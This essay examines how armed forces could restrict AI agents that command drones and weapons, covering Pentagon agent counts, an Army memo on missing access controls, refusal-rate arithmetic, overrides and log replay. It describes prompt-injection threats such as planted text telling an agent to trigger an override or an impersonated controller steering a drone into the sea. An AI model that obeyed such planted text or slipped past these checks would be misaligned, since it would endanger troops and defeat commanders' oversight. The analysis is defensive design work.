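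Some military equipment does resemble an industrial plant, though, because engineers can write down its limits in advance. A drone has a maximum safe altitude, a fuel level at which it must turn back and a border it must not cross. During radio silence, a transmitting radar is a critical state whatever the reason for switching it on. Filters on values and states could enforce these rules against an agent about as well as they would protect a boiler. They would work best where the readings come from the drone's own instruments and not from a shared map that the agent can edit. Checking that the drone is looking at the right boat is a different kind of problem, and the record of power stations and waterworks contains no filter for it.

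## Whether fine-grained permissions can be written and kept up

A drone's maximum safe altitude may stay the same for years, so engineers can write that limit once. But a permission to search area B with drone 3 until 10:00 expires that morning, and somebody has to write the next one. An officer who prefers a short list of tools can agree that a narrow permission is safer when it is right, and still doubt that a headquarters could keep hundreds of them right during a war.

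Narrow permissions can also do harm by blocking calls that a mission needs. Suppose a call has probability q of being harmful. Letting a harmful call through costs H, and refusing a good one costs D. Refusing is cheaper when qH > (1 − q)D, which is the same as

q > D / (D + H).

If a strike on the wrong target is 99 times as bad as a delay in striking the right one, the check should refuse any strike with more than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. It should refuse a warning only when the warning is more than 99 per cent likely to be false, if missing a real one is 99 times as bad as sending a false one. An order to fire and a warning to take cover could both go out through "send message", so a single default for that tool would be wrong for one of them. Nobody will know the chance of error or how bad each error would be exactly, but a unit can still set different defaults for different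 effects.

Writing permissions also delays the agent's deployment. Andrew Mapes, the Pentagon's acting principal deputy chief digital and AI officer, argued in spring 2026 that adversaries could pull ahead if the Pentagon didn't move fast, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026).

### More than 100,000 agents

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI models, in December 2025. It later added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets people who can't program build an agent from a plain-language description. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that users built more than 103,000 agents in under five weeks and had run 1.1 million sessions by mid-April. At about 180,000 sessions a week, the average agent ran fewer than twice a week. Some popular agents may run thousands of times, so many of the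 others were probably idle. If an idle agent on a command network kept its credentials, it would have permissions that nobody was monitoring.

Officials have not raised the count much since. In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer had put it at more than 100,000. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, gives a figure of more than half a million. Google sells the tool, so the officials' figure is safer to use, though older.

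The number will probably grow. ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil in August with its own feature for building custom assistants (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A Pentagon official said in September that the department would also put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*).

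Checking each of 100,000 agents' permissions for one hour a year would take about 56 full-time people, each working 1,800 hours. The Pentagon could afford that, but an hour would not be enough to write and test a permission record with seven fields for every tool. This supports the intelligence security official's statement to Defense One that tracking every agent was a major challenge.

Most of these agents don't need such records. The popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates on an unclassified network, and a person is supposed to review each draft. Fine-grained permissions matter for the agents that can command something, and it is unclear how many there are.

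For those agents, the speed at which tools are added and dropped could be a bigger problem than the number of tools. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 applications in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, and asked its engineers for a first version of each within 24 hours. About half are still in use. These figures come from one official's interview with the trade publication DefenseScoop, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no second report to confirm them. The applications did jobs such as summarising diplomatic cables and filling gaps in fuel data. If a headquarters built tools for commanding drones at the same pace, somebody would have to write permissions for more than two new tools a day, and later withdraw the permissions for tools it dropped.

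### The Army's memo on its own command system

Anduril's public documentation does not specify how an armed force restricts the users of Lattice. An Army memo describes the restrictions in one early system, the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The Army has built NGC2 around Lattice to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed the memo on 5 September 2025.

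"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," the memo read. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), which carried Reuters' report on the memo, any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need. This reversed the need-to-know rule that Saltzer and Schroeder used to illustrate least privilege. The system kept no log of users' actions. It also hosted outside companies' applications that had not been through the Army's security assessment, one of which had 25 high-severity flaws.

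Chiulli also blamed the way the Army was working. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the memo's description of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, a partner in the project, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, gave the most specific answer, saying the company had "turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", which had not been part of the first prototype, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*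 (2025).

If Luckey is right, the missing controls were fixed within weeks of the memo. But his answer also means that the first prototype lacked access controls its maker already had. Even with those controls turned on, somebody still has to decide who should see what. The public evidence that the repair worked comes mainly from the Army and its contractors.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the memo itself and said officials should raise such problems in conversation. That is probably faster, but it leaves no record for the next reviewer to compare with the system a year later.

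By August 2026 the Army was doing more checking. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that officials said each one went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews. In a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it while investigators worked out whether an attacker had compromised it. Quarantine blocks everything an application does. If that application had not been compromised, soldiers lost the use of it unnecessarily, which is tolerable in an exercise but might not be in a battle.

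### How a 1 per cent error rate adds up

Suppose a check wrongly refuses a proportion p of the good calls an agent makes, and that each refusal is independent of the others. The probability that a mission of n good calls meets at least one wrong refusal is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1 per cent and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The table gives the result for other invented values.

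| Good calls wrongly refused | 10-call mission | 50-call mission | 200-call mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A check that is right 99 times in 100 would therefore interrupt about two missions in five. To interrupt only one in twenty, it would have to be right 999 times in 1,000. Many interruptions would be harmless, because the agent could search with another drone or an officer could approve the call a minute later.

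Real refusals would also come in clusters. Suppose that nine missions in ten go as planned and meet no wrong refusals, while in the tenth something unforeseen happens and the check refuses 10 per cent of the good calls. The average over all missions is still 1 per cent, but this hides the fact that the wrong refusals all fall in about 10 per cent of missions, with about five in each, when the officers' plan has already failed.

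Published tests are too small to rule out even the 1 per cent rate of wrong refusals. ToolFence accepted all 227 legitimate calls in one test by its developers, Li and colleagues. A system that wrongly refused 1.3 per cent of legitimate calls would still pass that test without a mistake about one time in twenty, yet it would wrongly refuse at least one call in 48 per cent of 50-call missions. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 legitimate calls without a mistake.

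### Adding tools or adding records

A unit can write its limits as many narrow tools or as many records behind a few tools, and each approach creates work in a different place. With one narrow tool for each pairing of 8 task types and 20 assets, the agent would have 160 tools. If each description is 150 words long, it would have to read 24,000 words before its first report. It would probably also make more unneeded calls, as models did in the *OVERACT* tests.

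Long lists of tools also use up computing power. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said his department did not have enough of it and wanted models sized for their jobs.

Permission records kept behind the tool don't lengthen what the model reads, but people have to maintain them. Twelve agents with six tools each need 72 records. If a third of these change at every watch and each change takes ten minutes, one officer would spend half of an eight-hour watch making the changes. A unit could save most of that time with templates. The template for a coastal search could fix the sensors, altitude and priority, so that the officer fills in only the drones, areas and hours. But a mistake in the template would appear in every permission made from it.

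### Permissions drafted by a model

A language model could draft the records and leave an officer to approve them. In a similar Pentagon pilot reported by Edwards, AI agents do part of the security paperwork for authorising new software.

ToolFence's drafting model never reads outside material, so planted text cannot cause it to write a broad permission. But this also means the model cannot account for what the agent will learn during the task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reply to an email and attach a named file. The agent may first have to search a drive and look into several files, and the original plan can easily omit one of those steps. ToolFence sends a missing step to a second model for review, which makes the agent modestly slower and less useful.

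Another of their examples is harder. A user asks an agent to log in to a website, which sends a code to the user's mailbox and tells the agent to enter it on the next page. To finish the job, the agent has to follow instructions from a source other than the user. Military agents would often have to do the same. An air traffic controller might tell a military drone to descend, and the permission would have to allow this without letting an enemy who impersonates the controller crash the drone into the sea. The officer could name the controller in advance as a source the agent may obey and limit the controller's instructions to a band of altitudes. If the officer hadn't thought of the controller, the check would block a legitimate order.

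Approval by a person does little to catch such omissions, because an officer reading a draft can see a permission that is too wide but not one that is missing. Officers approving drafts all day would also start accepting them out of habit, as programmers do with permission prompts. They would review drafts more carefully if the software showed only what had changed, for example "two new commands since the last watch, both in area D". That would help them catch excess authority, but wrong refusals would still have to be found another way.

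### Permissions that end with the task

If permissions expire with the task, nobody has to remember to withdraw them. Half of Transportation Command's wartime tools fell out of use, and under such a rule their permissions would have lapsed too. ToolFence issues permissions separately for each task, so an approval from an earlier task cannot authorise anything in a later one, even if an attacker has planted a reference to it in the agent's memory.

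A permission can expire at the wrong moment. If a drone's search permission ends at 10:00 and the drone finds a suspicious boat at 09:58, the check would refuse the agent's request to keep watching the boat after two minutes. The permission could instead last until the task ends, but a drone that has lost contact cannot report that its task has ended, so the permission might last forever. A unit could use both limits and narrow the permission when the time runs out, so that the drone may keep filming from where it is but may not fly closer or switch on its radar.

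### Loosening limits step by step

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, starts its agents with narrow limits and widens them as the agents prove reliable. A task force that the command set up in April 2026 gives each agent the work role of a human specialist, such as a network analyst, and trains it in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, the head of the command, said the aim was to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time" (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). He said none of the agents had strayed.

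Ceder (2026) reports in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. For now, a person remains involved in all the work. The human team checks what the agents do and retrains them when necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

Giving agents the permissions of existing human roles saves a great deal of writing, because the Army already knows what a network analyst needs. But a human analyst's permissions can be broad because the analyst has training, a career to lose and a sense of when an order looks odd. An agent given the same permissions does not acquire those restraints with them. Retraining raises a further problem, because the board's evidence is about the agent before retraining. A retrained agent should arguably return to narrower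 limits until it has built up a new record.

The method also takes a lot of labour. The task force began with nearly a dozen people for a handful of roles. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 130 working days, so if checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it by hand, each two-day job would need 13 days of an analyst's time. The command would then have to check only samples of the work or loosen the limits faster than the checks justified.

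### Emergency overrides

An override lets a person push a refused tool call through and records that they did so. Some hospitals have an override called "breaking the glass", which lets a doctor who is denied access to a patient's file open it after giving a reason. Someone reviews the case later.

On a command network, the agent should never be able to use the override, because an attacker would plant text instructing it to. An officer's override should cover only one call, with the exact arguments shown on the screen. Each use must be logged where the agent cannot edit the record. The first NGC2 prototype could not have supported an override because it kept no log of what users did, so nobody could have reviewed how the override was used.

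An override also has to work under fire. According to Axios, an earlier version of the Army's tablet software made soldiers type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pressed the vendors for a single login. An override that awkward would be useless in an emergency, but if it took only a single tap, soldiers would soon use it out of habit.

How quickly the habit forms depends on the rate of wrong refusals. A headquarters that runs 20 missions a day, each with 50 legitimate tool calls, would see 10 wrong refusals a day at the 1 per cent rate, or about 300 a month. If planted text produced one harmful call a month and the check refused it, the officer would see about 300 wrong refusals for every correct one, and would probably override the correct one too. At 0.1 per cent, the ratio would still be a discouraging 30 to 1.

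Weapons have a better remedy. If the check refuses an agent's strike, an officer with authority to order the strike can order it directly with their own credentials, without changing the agent's permissions. A wrong refusal then loses only the time the officer takes to do the job by hand. This works as long as the crew can still order strikes by hand. At the Army's exercise in the Mojave Desert this summer, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use their new tablets, and some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed.

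### Replaying old missions

A unit can find wrong refusals before they affect a mission by testing its proposed permissions on logs of past missions. Software checks every call in a log against the permissions, without carrying any out, and lists the ones it would have refused. An officer then marks which of those calls were legitimate. The number marked, divided by the number of legitimate calls in the log, is an estimate of p.

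The log has to record each call and the state of the network at that moment, because a rule that depends on the weapons control order or on whether a drone is free cannot be tested against a list of commands alone.

Replaying a log is most reliable up to the first refusal in each mission. After that, a real agent would have received an error and tried something else, so the rest of the log describes a mission that would not have happened. A unit can therefore estimate fairly well how many missions would have met a refusal, but less well how much trouble the refusal would have caused. Logs of human operators are also an imperfect guide, since an agent may make more calls than a person for the same job.

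Showing an error rate below 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 legitimate calls, or 60 missions of 50 calls each. Anduril reported 26 live howitzer missions from one NGC2 exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, in September 2025. If each mission involved about 50 calls, which is a guess, two or three such exercises would supply enough calls. Anduril planned to alternate three weeks of development with a field trial, so a unit on that schedule would have to repeat the replay about once a month. With the logs already collected, each repeat would take a computer and a few hours of an officer's time.

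A related defence, AttriGuard, replays the agent instead of the log. According to Li and colleagues, it reruns the agent before each call with the influence of outside material reduced, and checks whether the agent would still propose the same call. They note that this takes extra time and may misjudge legitimate actions in long jobs. An agent that changed its plan because of a genuine report of enemy boats might look as if an attacker had taken it over.

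Logs of old missions record only what happened, so testers would have to change them. They could remove drone 3 from a log halfway through and see whether the permissions let the agent use drone 9 instead, or move the enemy into an area that no permission mentions. They would also need to add harmful calls, such as a false label or a search that leaves the coast unwatched, and count how many get through, because otherwise a check that allowed everything would get a perfect score.
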